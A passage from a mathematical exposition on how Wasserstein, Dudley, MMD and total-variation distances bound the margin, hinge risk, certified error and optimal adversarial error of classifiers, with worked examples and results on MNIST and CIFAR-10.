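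$W_1$ also sets a lower limit on this average. If the optimal transport plan moves a positive example by a distance t, any function that satisfies the classifier's constraints has a slope of at least 2/t there. Because 1/t is convex, the average of 2/t is at least 2 divided by the average of t. The average of t is $W_1$, so the average slope over the positive examples is at least $2/W_1$. The same holds for the negative examples. In the 1,000-pair example, this lower limit is 0.20, close to the actual average of 0.22.

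If $W_1$ is small, every score function that separates the examples with score margins of at least 1 must be steep, both at its steepest point and on average. A large $W_1$ doesn't guarantee that a smooth classifier exists, because a single close pair of examples from opposite classes can rule one out. The inequality therefore supports only one direction of the inverse relation that Sriperumbudur and colleagues describe between the smoothness of a classifier and the distance between the classes.

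### The Dudley metric and support vector machines

The only property of the Lipschitz constant that the proof uses is that dividing f by it gives a function in the class that defines $W_1$. If we replace the Lipschitz constant with another norm of f, and use the functions of norm at most 1 to define an integral probability metric, the same three steps show that 1 divided by the norm of f is at most half that metric.

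For the Dudley metric, the norm is the largest absolute value of f plus its Lipschitz constant. The bounded Lipschitz classifier, as Sriperumbudur's group calls it, minimises this sum under the same constraints. One solution is g clipped to the range from −1 to 1. Its norm is 1 + 2/δ, so its margin, defined as the inverse of the norm, is δ/(δ + 2).

For MMD, the norm is that of the kernel's Hilbert space, and the classifier is a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM). An SVM represents each input as a vector in this space and separates the classes by a hyperplane as far as possible from the nearest examples. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *Kernel Choice and Classifiability for RKHS Embeddings of Probability Distributions*, give the bound as

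$$\frac{1}{\|f_{\mathrm{svm}}\|_{\mathcal H}} \le \frac{\mathrm{MMD}(P_m, Q_n)}{2}.$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the means of the two classes in the kernel's Hilbert space. Each mean lies in the convex hull of its class, so the hulls cannot be further apart than the means. The margin of a separating hyperplane, which is its distance to the nearest point of either class, is therefore at most half the MMD.

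The table below compares each margin with its bound on two small data sets. The SVM has no offset term, as in the theorem, and uses the Gaussian kernel from the earlier comparison of metrics.

| Classifier and metric | Margin, {3, 6} against {0, 1} | Bound | Margin, {0, 10} against {1, 20} | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz classifier, $W_1$ | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Bounded Lipschitz classifier, Dudley metric | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
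| SVM, MMD | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Each row uses its own norm for the margin, so a margin can be compared only with the bound in the same row. The Dudley and MMD bounds are much tighter here because these two metrics, unlike $W_1$, are bounded, so distant examples cannot increase them without limit.

These bounds can also be loose. *Kernel Choice and Classifiability* warns of this for SVMs with few support vectors, the training examples that determine the hyperplane. The other examples still affect the class means, and hence the MMD, but not the margin. In both data sets in the table, all four examples are support vectors.

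For this kernel, the SVM's margin is also a valid certified radius at every training example, because the distance between two inputs in the Hilbert space never exceeds their distance on the line. The same is true of the bounded Lipschitz classifier, because its norm is at least as large as its Lipschitz constant. Neither classifier can certify a radius greater than δ/2 for all the examples at once, so their tighter bounds do not mean greater robustness.

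### What happens when the classes overlap

If the same input appears in both classes, no function can satisfy the constraints, because its score at that input would have to be both at least 1 and at most −1. $W_1$ can still be large. It is 5 when the positives are at 0 and 10 and the negatives are at 0 and 20, although no classifier can label all four examples correctly.

Distributions can also overlap even when no input repeats in the training set. A Lipschitz function can then fit every label, as *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) notes, but its constant may be very large. Adding training examples can only shrink the smallest gap between the classes. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that on a bounded region the $W_1$ between the samples converges to the $W_1$ between P and Q. If P and Q overlap but differ, the margin therefore tends to zero as the sample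 grows, while the bound approaches a positive number.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet handle overlap with a soft-margin version, which lets some examples miss the required score at a price. It minimises

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) + C \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\; \xi_i \ge 0,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the shortfall of example i, equal to its hinge loss at the optimum, and C sets the price. A linear programme finds the best scores at the training examples, and a formula based on distances extends them to all other inputs.

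For positives at 0 and 10 and negatives at 1 and 20, a penalty above 1 per unit of shortfall gives the original solution, with L = 2. If the penalty is between 1/11 and 1, the best L drops to 0.2, which raises 1/L from 0.5 to 5. The examples at 10 and 20 keep scores of 1 and −1, but the scores at 0 and 1 differ by only 0.2, and their shortfalls add up to 1.8. As a result, 1/L is no longer a certified radius for every example.

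Another option is to drop some training examples completely. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013), in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, note that allowing training errors can greatly reduce the Lipschitz constant, but an algorithm must then decide which examples to drop. To reach a constant of L, it has to drop at least one example from every pair that has opposite labels and is closer than 2/L. In the same data set, dropping the positive at 0 raises the margin from 0.5 to 4.5, and dropping the negative at 1 instead raises it to 5. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that comes close to the best trade-off between training errors and the Lipschitz constant, as measured by its bound on the error rate for new inputs.

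In the soft-margin problem, $W_1$ also determines when a non-constant score can be better than a constant one. A constant score has a total shortfall of at least 4 on these four examples. A score with Lipschitz constant L can reduce that total by at most 11L, where 11 is the smallest total distance of any transport plan, or twice $W_1$. If the weight on the total shortfall is below 1/11, the weighted reduction is smaller than the penalty on L, so the best score is constant. $W_1$ thus limits how much a Lipschitz score can reduce an average loss. For a loss that is linear in the score, Sriperumbudur's group shows that $W_1$ equals the negative of the lowest possible risk.

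## How does the Wasserstein distance limit the risk of a Lipschitz classifier?

$W_1$ limits the risk of a Lipschitz classifier more directly than it limits the margin, because risk and $W_1$ are both averages, while the margin depends on the closest pair of examples. For a loss that is linear in the score, the lowest risk of a 1-Lipschitz classifier is exactly $-W_1$. For the hinge loss and certified errors, $W_1$ gives lower bounds. The ordinary error rate depends on total variation instead.

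### An integral probability metric as an optimal risk

Let θ be the proportion of inputs that belong to the positive class. Sriperumbudur and colleagues use a loss of −f(x)/θ for a positive input and f(x)/(1 − θ) for a negative one. This loss falls without limit as positive inputs score higher and negative inputs score lower. They prove that if the score function f must come from a class $\mathcal F$ that contains the negative of each of its functions, the lowest possible risk is $-\gamma_{\mathcal F}(P, Q)$, the negative of the IPM that $\mathcal F$ defines.

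1. **The class proportions cancel.** The risk of f is
$$\theta\, \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[-\frac{f}{\theta}\right] + (1-\theta)\, \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\frac{f}{1-\theta}\right] = -\left(\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f\right).$$
2. **Minimising the risk maximises the difference in means.** The lowest risk over $\mathcal F$ is therefore the negative of the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f$.
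3. **The absolute value makes no difference.** As with $W_1$, this is because −f is allowed whenever f is. The largest difference in means is therefore the IPM.

The 1-Lipschitz functions satisfy the condition on $\mathcal F$, and so do the classes that define total variation, the Dudley metric and MMD.

The faulty machines have readings of 3 and 6 and the sound ones have readings of 0 and 1, so $W_1$ between the two classes is 4. The classes are equally common, so the loss is −2f(x) for a faulty machine and 2f(x) for a sound one. The score f(x) = x − 2 gives losses of −4, −2, −2 and −8 at 0, 1, 3 and 6. The risk is the average of these losses, −4, and no 1-Lipschitz score has a lower risk.

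For MMD, the best score has an explicit formula. It is proportional to the average kernel similarity of x to the positive examples minus its average similarity to the negative ones. Sriperumbudur's group points out that the sign of this score is the decision of the Parzen window classifier, which assigns each input to the class it resembles more on average.

### Why the linear loss is a poor stand-in for the error rate

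Adding a constant to a score changes its decisions but not its difference in means. The score x + 100 has the same linear risk as x − 2, yet it labels every machine faulty and is wrong about half of them.

Choosing the best threshold afterwards does not always solve the problem. Suppose 60% of faulty machines read 0 and 40% read 2, while half of the sound machines read 1 and half read 3. Readings from opposite classes are at least 1 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz score can equal ½ at 0 and 2 and −½ at 1 and 3. This score classifies every machine correctly, and its means on the two classes differ by 1.

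The score −x has a larger difference in means, −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, which equals $W_1$. Apart from added constants, it is the only optimal score on these readings. From 0 to 3, the readings alternate between faulty and sound machines, starting with faulty, so no threshold on the score separates the classes. The best threshold labels only the reading of 0 as faulty and misses 40% of the faulty machines, so the error rate is 20% if the classes are equally common.

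This score has a lower linear loss than the error-free score. Adding ½ to it makes the two scores agree at 0 and 1, and it is then lower by 2 at both 2 and 3. That is worse for the faulty reading of 2 but better for the sound reading of 3, which carries more weight (50% of its class against 40%). In the linear loss, an extra unit of score on an already correct input counts as much as a unit that would correct a mistake, so training methods based on $W_1$ add a classification penalty.

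The linear loss also gives the two classes equal total weight, whereas the error rate weights each class by its frequency. If 1% of machines are faulty, the loss is −100f(x) for a faulty machine and about 1.01f(x) for a sound one.

### A lower bound on the hinge risk

The hinge loss stops falling once the score margin reaches 1, so a large score on one input cannot compensate for a mistake on another. $W_1$ still limits the hinge risk. The derivation below assumes that the two classes are equally common and that f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L.

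1. The hinge loss is never less than 1 − y f(x).
2. Averaging over both classes shows that the hinge risk is at least $1 - \tfrac12(\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f)$.
3. The function f/L is 1-Lipschitz, so the difference in means is at most $L\,W_1$. Therefore

$$\text{hinge risk} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{L\, W_1(P,Q)}{2}.$$

A score of zero everywhere has a hinge risk of 1, and a score with Lipschitz constant $L$ can lower this by at most $L\,W_1/2$. A hinge risk of zero therefore requires $L$ to be at least $2/W_1$, which is the margin bound from the previous section.

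For the machine readings, the bound is 1 − 2L. The table compares it with the lowest hinge risk that any score with Lipschitz constant L can reach.

| Lipschitz constant L | Lower bound | Lowest possible hinge risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | none (negative) | 0 |

The bound is exact up to L = 1/3 because the readings span a distance of 6. When L is at most 1/3, scores on the data differ by at most 2, so we can shift the best function for $W_1$ until all its scores lie between −1 and 1. The hinge loss then equals 1 − y f(x), and step 1 holds with equality. The same argument applies to any data when L is at most 2/Δ, where Δ is the diameter of the data, the largest distance between two inputs.

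For larger L, the lowest hinge risk is exactly 1 minus half of an IPM over the L-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1, because clipping scores to this range never raises the hinge loss. This IPM is at most $L\,W_1$ because its functions are L-Lipschitz, and at most the total variation because their values lie between −1 and 1.

*Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) studies a closely related metric, based on 1-Lipschitz functions with values between 0 and 1. On a bounded domain, this metric approaches zero exactly when $W_1$ does. So for a fixed L, the lowest hinge risk on such a domain approaches 1 only if $W_1$ approaches zero.

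### A lower bound on the certified error

Let e be the share of inputs, over the whole distribution, that are misclassified or not certified at radius r. This equals 1 minus the certified robust accuracy. A second derivation bounds e when the classes are equally common and the certified radius is |f(x)|/L.

1. Clip f to the range from −Lr to Lr and call the result g. Clipping never increases a Lipschitz constant, so $\mathbb{E}_P g - \mathbb{E}_Q g \le L\,W_1$.
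2. If an input is correct and certified at radius r, then y f(x) is at least Lr, so y g(x) = Lr. For every other input, y g(x) is at least −Lr.
3. The average of y g(x) is therefore at least (1 − e)Lr − eLr = (1 − 2e)Lr. Because the classes are equally common, the same average is half the difference in means, which is at most $L\,W_1/2$.
4. Dividing by Lr gives $1 - 2e \le W_1/(2r)$, and rearranging gives

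$$e \;\ge\; \frac12\left(1 - \frac{W_1(P,Q)}{2r}\right).$$

The constant L cancels because rescaling a score does not change its certificates. The bound is positive only if $W_1$ is less than 2r. The factor of 2 arises because inputs on opposite sides of the boundary must be at least 2r apart if each is at least r from it.

Giordano's doctoral thesis, *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023), proves an equivalent inequality differently. Each class has a cumulative distribution of scores, which gives the share of its inputs that score at most t. If few inputs are misclassified or uncertified, the two curves are far apart for every t between −r and r, so the area between them is large. That area is the $W_1$ distance between the two score distributions, which cannot exceed the $W_1$ distance between the two input distributions because the classifier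 is 1-Lipschitz.

For example, let P be a point mass at 0, and let Q have half its mass at 0 and half at 4. Turning P into Q requires moving half the mass a distance of 4, so $W_1 = 2$.

| Radius r | Lower bound on e | Lowest possible e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.99 | 0.249 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The score 2 − x has a boundary at 2 and certifies both 0 and 4 at any radius up to 2. Its only errors are the negative inputs at 0, which make up a quarter of all inputs. At r = 1 the bound misses these errors because it depends only on the average distance moved, not on how much mass stays in place. At r = 3, no classifier can certify 0 as positive and 4 as negative, since they are less than 6 apart. At least half of the inputs must therefore fail, but the bound is only a third. An exact limit that holds for every classifier needs a transport cost that depends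 on whether mass moves further than 2r.

### Why total variation determines the error rate

The linear loss does lead to the lowest error rate if we limit the size of the scores instead of their slope. With equally common classes and scores between −1 and 1, the best score is +1 wherever P has more mass than Q and −1 elsewhere. The average of y f(x) is then 1 minus twice the error rate. By the theorem above, the same average is half of the total variation (TV), which here has a maximum of 2. Therefore

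$$\text{lowest error rate} = \frac12 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{4}.$$

Giordano states the same result in terms of the sum of the two classes' error rates, with total variation scaled to a maximum of 1. In the example with masses at 0 and 4, the total variation is 1 and the lowest error rate is 0.25.

Requiring a 1-Lipschitz score does not raise this minimum, because such scores can have any decision boundary. $W_1$, however, may be small when the error is zero and large when the error is close to one half:

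| Distributions | $W_1$ | Total variation | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two point masses 0.01 apart | 0.01 | 2 | 0 |
| The same point mass, but with 1% of Q moved by 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.495 |

A small $W_1$ does not rule out an accurate classifier. In the first case, a threshold halfway between the points classifies everything correctly, but no input can have a certified radius above 0.005. A 1-Lipschitz score also has a hinge risk of at least 0.995, and reducing that risk to zero requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 200.

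In the second case, 99% of the negative inputs coincide with the positive ones. A classifier can recognise the remaining 1% with a very large margin, but that lowers the balanced error rate by only half a percentage point. Moving that 1% ten times as far would raise $W_1$ to 100 and leave the error rate unchanged.

### When a large Wasserstein distance guarantees a low error

The second example relies on some inputs being very far apart. If no two inputs are more than Δ apart, a large $W_1$ requires much of the mass to move. Under this assumption, Giordano proves two upper bounds on the error of some 1-Lipschitz classifier. The thesis uses the sum of the classes' error rates, which we can halve to get the overall error when the classes are equally common.

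The first bound uses the best function for $W_1$, the one that minimises the linear risk. Its scores span a range of at most Δ, and the area between the two cumulative distributions of scores is $W_1$. Somewhere in that range, the curves must therefore differ by at least $W_1/\Delta$. A threshold at that point gives

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \frac12\left(1 - \frac{W_1(P,Q)}{\Delta}\right).$$

Giordano's statement omits a "1 −" before the error, but the proof supports the inequality above, up to an arbitrarily small factor. In the example where the linear loss led to 20% error, $W_1$ is 1.2 and Δ is 3, so the bound is 30%. When 1% of the mass moves by 1,000, the bound is 49.5%, which is exact.

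The second bound covers certified errors. For any radius r below Δ/2, some 1-Lipschitz score has

$$e \;\le\; \frac{\Delta - W_1(P,Q)}{\Delta - 2r}.$$

We can prove this with Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity greatly exceeds its mean. We shift the function that attains $W_1$ so that its scores lie between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. The shortfall Δ/2 − y f(x) is then non-negative, and its mean is (Δ − $W_1$)/2. An input that is wrong or uncertified has a shortfall greater than Δ/2 − r. The share of such inputs is therefore at most the mean shortfall divided by Δ/2 − r, which is the bound.

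A constant score achieves e = ½, so the second bound is useful only when $W_1$ exceeds Δ/2 + r. The machine readings have Δ = 6 and $W_1$ = 4, so the bound at r = 0.5 is 0.4, even though the score x − 2 certifies all four readings at that radius.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues offer a way to avoid the diameter. They prove that

$$\mathrm{TV} \;\ge\; \frac{W_1\,\beta}{W_1 - \beta},$$

where β is the Dudley metric. A lower bound on total variation is an upper bound on the lowest error rate. For the machine readings, with $W_1$ = 4 and β = 1, total variation is at least 1.33 and the lowest error rate at most 0.167. If the faulty readings move to 13 and 16, the limit on the error rate falls to about 0.012, while the diameter bound gives 0.063. This inequality applies to classifiers in general and does not guarantee a certified radius.

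### Estimating the Wasserstein distance from samples

In practice, we don't know P and Q, and have only m examples from P and n from Q. The natural estimate is $W_1(P_m, Q_n)$, the distance between the samples. Sriperumbudur's group computes it with a linear programme that has one variable per example and constraints for each pair of examples.

This estimate is too high on average. The supremum in the definition of $W_1$ is computed on the sample, so it also reflects the sample's accidental features, and the estimate's average value is at least the true distance. In simulations with known distances and 250 examples per class, Sriperumbudur and colleagues found a large bias in high dimensions. In one and five dimensions, the estimates improved as the samples grew.

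They also prove that, for distributions on a bounded convex region of d-dimensional space with d greater than 2, the error is at most of order $m^{-1/d}$ when both samples have size m. At that rate, halving the error requires $2^d$ times as many examples, which is 32 times as many in five dimensions and about $10^{925}$ times as many in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image. The MMD with a bounded kernel has an error of order $m^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

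The rate can be faster if images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove nearly tight rates for a large class of distributions and show that the rate for a single distribution can change greatly as the sample grows. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) accordingly states its sample sizes in terms of the distribution's Wasserstein dimension. Even if that dimension were only 20, halving the error would take about a million times as many examples.

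Total variation is even harder to estimate. Two samples from continuous distributions almost never share an input, so the total variation between them is 2 even if P and Q are identical. Sriperumbudur's group suggests estimating lower bounds instead. One is the MMD divided by the square root of the largest value of k(x, x), where k is the kernel. This square root is 1 for the Gaussian kernel.

### What this means for images

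The bias affects upper and lower bounds on risk in opposite ways. Suppose both classes are noise, with each of the 3,072 coordinates uniform between 0 and 1. Then P = Q, $W_1$ is zero and every classifier is wrong half the time. Two such images are typically about 22.6 apart in the $\ell_2$ norm. With 5,000 images per class, even the closest pair is almost certainly more than 20 apart, so the estimate of $W_1$ exceeds 20.

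Applied to these samples with Δ = 25, Giordano's first bound guarantees that some 1-Lipschitz classifier has an error rate of at most 10%. The guarantee holds for the samples, which the nearest-neighbour rule classifies perfectly, but the error rate on new images is still 50%. An upper bound on the error computed from the estimated distance therefore applies only to the training examples.

Overestimating $W_1$ weakens the lower bounds on hinge risk and certified error but leaves them valid. For a given Δ, a confidence limit for these bounds does not depend on the dimension. Replacing one of m examples changes the estimate of $W_1$ by at most Δ/m, so the estimate is rarely far from its expected value, which is at least the true $W_1$. For pixel values between 0 and 1, Δ is at most √3072 ≈ 55.4. With 5,000 images per class, McDiarmid's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the true $W_1$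 is at most the estimate plus 1.36.

This margin of error is still too wide for small perturbations. The bound on certified error is positive only if $W_1 < 2r$, and even with an estimate of zero, we could not confirm that for a radius $r$ below 0.68. The 1-Lipschitz network described earlier had a certified radius of only about 0.24 on its CIFAR-10 image.

To transfer Giordano's upper bounds to new images, we need a lower bound on the true $W_1$. A 1-Lipschitz network can provide one, because the difference between its mean outputs on the two distributions never exceeds $W_1$. If we train the network on one set of images and measure this difference on another, the sampling error shrinks as $m^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs with Divergences Proposed for Training* (Im, Ma and colleagues, 2018) used such a split to compare real images with those from image generators.

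How close this bound comes to $W_1$ depends on the network. *Sandwich Slice* (2026) notes that a restricted class of 1-Lipschitz functions gives exact values only if it contains an optimal function for $W_1$. Li and colleagues cite evidence that gradient-norm-preserving networks, whose layers pass gradients back without shrinking them, give tighter lower bounds than other Lipschitz networks.

Even a tight estimate might not be enough for images. With Δ = 55.4, the bound on certified error is useful only if $W_1$ exceeds 27.7 + r. The two classes would have to differ, on average, by more than half the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one, which seems unlikely for ordinary photographs.

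## How robust could any classifier be on the same data?

$W_1$ depends on the average distance that mass must move, while the lowest possible error under an attack of radius r depends only on which inputs from opposite classes lie within 2r of each other. The attacker can move both inputs in such a pair to the same point, where no classifier can label both correctly. Counting these pairs gives the exact lowest error that any classifier can have under attack.

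### The exact limit

An input is an adversarial error if some perturbation of length at most r, including no perturbation at all, gives it the wrong label. The adversarial error rate is therefore 1 minus the robust accuracy. Let $C_r$ be the smallest share of mass that any coupling of P and Q must move farther than 2r:

$$C_r(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\; \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\left[d(x,x') > 2r\right].$$

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that if the classes are equally common,

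$$\text{lowest adversarial error} = \frac{1 - C_r(P,Q)}{2}.$$

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof, which the third step below follows.

1. **A close pair costs one error.** Let x be a positive input and x′ a negative one, at most 2r apart. Their midpoint is within r of both. Whichever label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of them, so at least one of the two is an adversarial error.
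2. **A coupling adds up these errors.** The best coupling moves a share $1 - C_r$ of the mass by at most 2r. Every such pair contains an adversarial error, so the error rates of the two classes add up to at least $1 - C_r$. Each class makes up half of all inputs, so the overall rate is at least half of that.
3. **Some classifier does this well.** By Strassen's theorem, $C_r$ is the supremum of $P(A) - Q(A^{2r})$ over closed sets A, where $A^{2r}$ contains every point within 2r of A. Choose an A that attains this value, or comes arbitrarily close, and label every point within r of A as positive. No attack succeeds on a positive input in A, so the positive class has an error rate of at most 1 − P(A). An attacker can push a negative input into the positive region only if the input lies in $A^{2r}$, so the negative class has an error rate of at most $Q(A^{2r})$. The two rates add up to at most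 $1 - C_r$.

The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions and allows any measurable classifier, so a network with a fixed architecture can't do better. Bhagoji and colleagues also allow attacks that no norm describes. They require each input to have a non-empty, closed set of permitted perturbations that varies with the input in a suitably continuous way, and they prove that some classifier then attains the minimum. Two inputs conflict if their sets overlap. In spaces without midpoints, such as strings under edit distance, two inputs can be within 2r of each other even though the balls of radius r around them don't overlap.

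In Euclidean space, the limit is no higher for 1-Lipschitz classifiers, because they can have any decision boundary.

### The limit for a finite sample

With n examples in each class, we connect every positive example to every negative example within 2r of it, then choose as many of these pairs as possible without using any example twice. If this maximum matching has k pairs, the lowest adversarial error any classifier can achieve on the sample is k/(2n).

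Bhagoji's group points out that, for finite data, their theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory. It implies that k is also the smallest number of examples we must remove so that no two remaining examples from opposite classes are within 2r of each other. The nearest-neighbour rule on the remaining examples then withstands every attack on them, because an attacked example is still within r of its original position but more than r from every remaining example of the other class.

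For the machine readings, with faulty machines at 3 and 6 and sound ones at 0 and 1, the limit rises in two steps.

| Radius r | Largest matching | Lowest adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | No pairs | 0 |
| From 1 to just below 2.5 | 3 with 1 | 25% |
| 2.5 and above | 3 with 0, and 6 with 1 | 50% |

### Why the Wasserstein bound is weaker

Markov's inequality connects this limit to $W_1$. In any coupling, the share of mass that moves farther than 2r is at most the average distance moved divided by 2r. For the cheapest transport plan, that average is $W_1$, so

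$$C_r \le \frac{W_1}{2r} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1 - C_r}{2} \ge \frac12\left(1 - \frac{W_1}{2r}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the lower bound on certified error from the previous section.

The earlier example, with P at 0 and Q split equally between 0 and 4, shows how loose the $W_1$ bound is. Half the mass has to move a distance of 4, so $C_r$ is ½ for r below 2 and zero from r = 2 onwards. The lowest adversarial error is therefore 0.25 for r below 2 and 0.5 from r = 2 onwards, whereas the $W_1$ bound is zero at r = 1 and a third at r = 3. At exactly r = 2, the attacker can move inputs at both 0 and 4 to the point 2, so the lowest error is already 0.5. The previous section gave 0.25 at this radius because a certified radius of exactly 2 counted as sufficient there.

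$C_r$ is a transport cost like $W_1$, but instead of weighting each move by its distance, it assigns 0 to moves of up to 2r and 1 to all longer moves. At r = 0, $C_r$ is the total variation, scaled to a maximum of 1, and the formula gives the lowest ordinary error rate.

Pydi and Jog note that $C_r$ is not a metric when $r > 0$. For point masses at $0$, $2r$ and $4r$, $C_r$ is 0 between the first and second and between the second and third, but 1 between the first and third. This violates the triangle inequality, which every IPM satisfies, so $C_r$ is not an IPM for any class of functions.

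### The infinity-Wasserstein distance

Pydi and Jog also apply Markov's inequality to powers of the distance. This shows that $C_r$ is at most $(W_p/2r)^p$, where the p-Wasserstein distance $W_p$ is the p-th root of the lowest possible average of $d(x,x')^p$. In the example at r = 3, the resulting lower bound on the error rises from 0.33 for p = 1 to 0.39 for p = 2 and 0.496 for p = 10, compared with an exact value of 0.5.

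As p grows, $W_p$ approaches the infinity-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$, the smallest distance δ for which some coupling moves no mass farther than δ. In the example, half the mass has to move a distance of 4, so $W_\infty$ is 4, while $W_1$ is 2.

Pydi and Jog prove that $C_r$ is zero exactly when $W_\infty \le 2r$, so no classifier can do better than guessing once the radius reaches $W_\infty/2$. For the machine readings, $W_\infty$ is 5, which gives a radius of 2.5, as in the table. However, $W_\infty$ doesn't depend on how much mass has to move that far. If 1% of the mass has to move by 1,000, $W_\infty$ is 1,000, although the lowest error is 0.495 at every radius below 500.

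An attacker who can move each input by at most r has the same worst-case effect on a classifier's risk as one who can replace each class-conditional distribution with any other within $W_\infty$ distance r. An attacker with the same budget in $W_1$ is stronger, because they can move a few inputs very far.

Suppose one class is uniform on [0, 1], the other is a point mass at 0, and the budget is 0.3. An attacker who moves each input by at most 0.3 can force an error of 0.3. An attacker with a $W_1$ budget can force an error of 0.5 by making the two distributions identical, since they are only 0.5 apart in $W_1$. Pydi and Jog use the same distributions with a budget of 0.75 and report an error of 3/8 for the first attacker, but their theorem gives 0.5.

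### Limits for two classes of images

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limit for classes 3 and 7 of three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used 2,000 training images per class.

In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the limit for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero until r = 0.5. At that radius, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so the limit jumps to 50%. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the radius at which no classifier could beat guessing was much larger for CIFAR-10 than for the other two datasets. When networks were trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, the gap between their error and the limit widened as the radius grew. The gap widened especially on CIFAR-10, where training stopped converging beyond an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5.

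Pydi and Jog compared classes 3 and 5 in the same collections and in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They sampled 5,000 images per class from every collection except CIFAR-10, for which they don't state a sample size. The CIFAR-10 limit stayed at zero up to an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 40/255, five times the 8/255 that researchers commonly use to test robustness on this collection.

They then replaced each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it, to represent training with added noise. When the standard deviation was half the mean distance between images of opposite classes, the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3 was at least 25%, compared with zero for the original images. This result is weak evidence about ordinary photographs because the noise is so strong. For two images at the mean distance, the noise alone would cause an error of about 16%.

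### Limits for more than two classes

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the exact limit to any number of classes. The classifier may choose labels at random. Let $q_i$ be the probability that it labels example i correctly under the worst attack. If an attacker can move several examples from different classes to one point, the probabilities of their labels at that point add up to at most 1, so their $q_i$ do too. A linear programme that maximises the average $q_i$ under these constraints gives the highest possible robust accuracy. With suitable weights in the average, it also covers classes of unequal size.

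Randomising a classifier's predictions can improve the best achievable robust accuracy with as few as three classes, but never with two. Suppose one example of each of three classes sits at each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. If the attacker can move each example a distance r between 1 and about 1.15, they can bring any two examples together but not all three. A deterministic classifier can then protect only one example, so its robust accuracy is at most a third. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each shared point protects every example with probability ½. From r ≈ 1.15, the attacker can move all three examples to the centre, and randomising no longer helps.

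For larger problems, finding every conflict takes too much computation. Dai and colleagues therefore computed lower and upper bounds on the ten-class limit. For the lower bound, they used only conflicts among two, three or four examples. For the upper bound, they estimated how many examples a deterministic classifier can protect at once. On the full training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two bounds were nearly equal at small $\ell_2$ radii. At a radius of 3 on CIFAR-10, they found about 3 million conflicts among three images and 10 million among four, but including them did not change the lower bound.

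The lower bound on error for CIFAR-10 was zero at $\ell_2$ radii of 1 and 2, where the best certified networks at the time had errors of 0.6 and 0.8. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the multiclass limits to other losses.

### Separation in a sample and in the distribution

A limit of exactly zero at radius r means no two examples from different classes lie within 2r of each other. Pydi and Jog's result therefore implies that images from classes 3 and 5 of CIFAR-10 are more than 80/255 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, provided the reported zero is not rounded.

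The same may not be true of the distribution the images came from. The two classes of noise images in the previous section had the same distribution, so the true limit is 50% at every radius, but the limit for the sample is almost certainly zero up to an $\ell_2$ radius of 10.

As with estimates of $W_1$, the classes look easier to separate in a sample, on average, than they really are, so the limit averaged over samples is never higher than the true limit. Pydi and Jog therefore warn that the true limit may be above zero at large radii. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* uses optimal transport to derive central limit theorems for adversarial training, which describe sampling error in large samples.

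The true limit can't exceed the adversarial error of any actual classifier, so a network's certified error on new images is an upper bound on it, apart from sampling error. If Dai's figure of 0.6 comes from new images, the true limit for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 could be anywhere from zero to about 0.6. Another approach is to make assumptions about the distribution. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives explicit bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of the class-conditional distributions.

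### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Tsipras and colleagues argued that even the best robust classifier may have to give up some ordinary accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that this sacrifice is unnecessary when the classes are separated. It proves that if the data distribution is r-separated, meaning that inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some score function classifies every input correctly under attacks of radius r. Within a distance r of each input, this function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.

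The function g from the section on margins, with δ = 2r, has both properties if we measure its distances to all possible inputs of each class instead of to the training examples.

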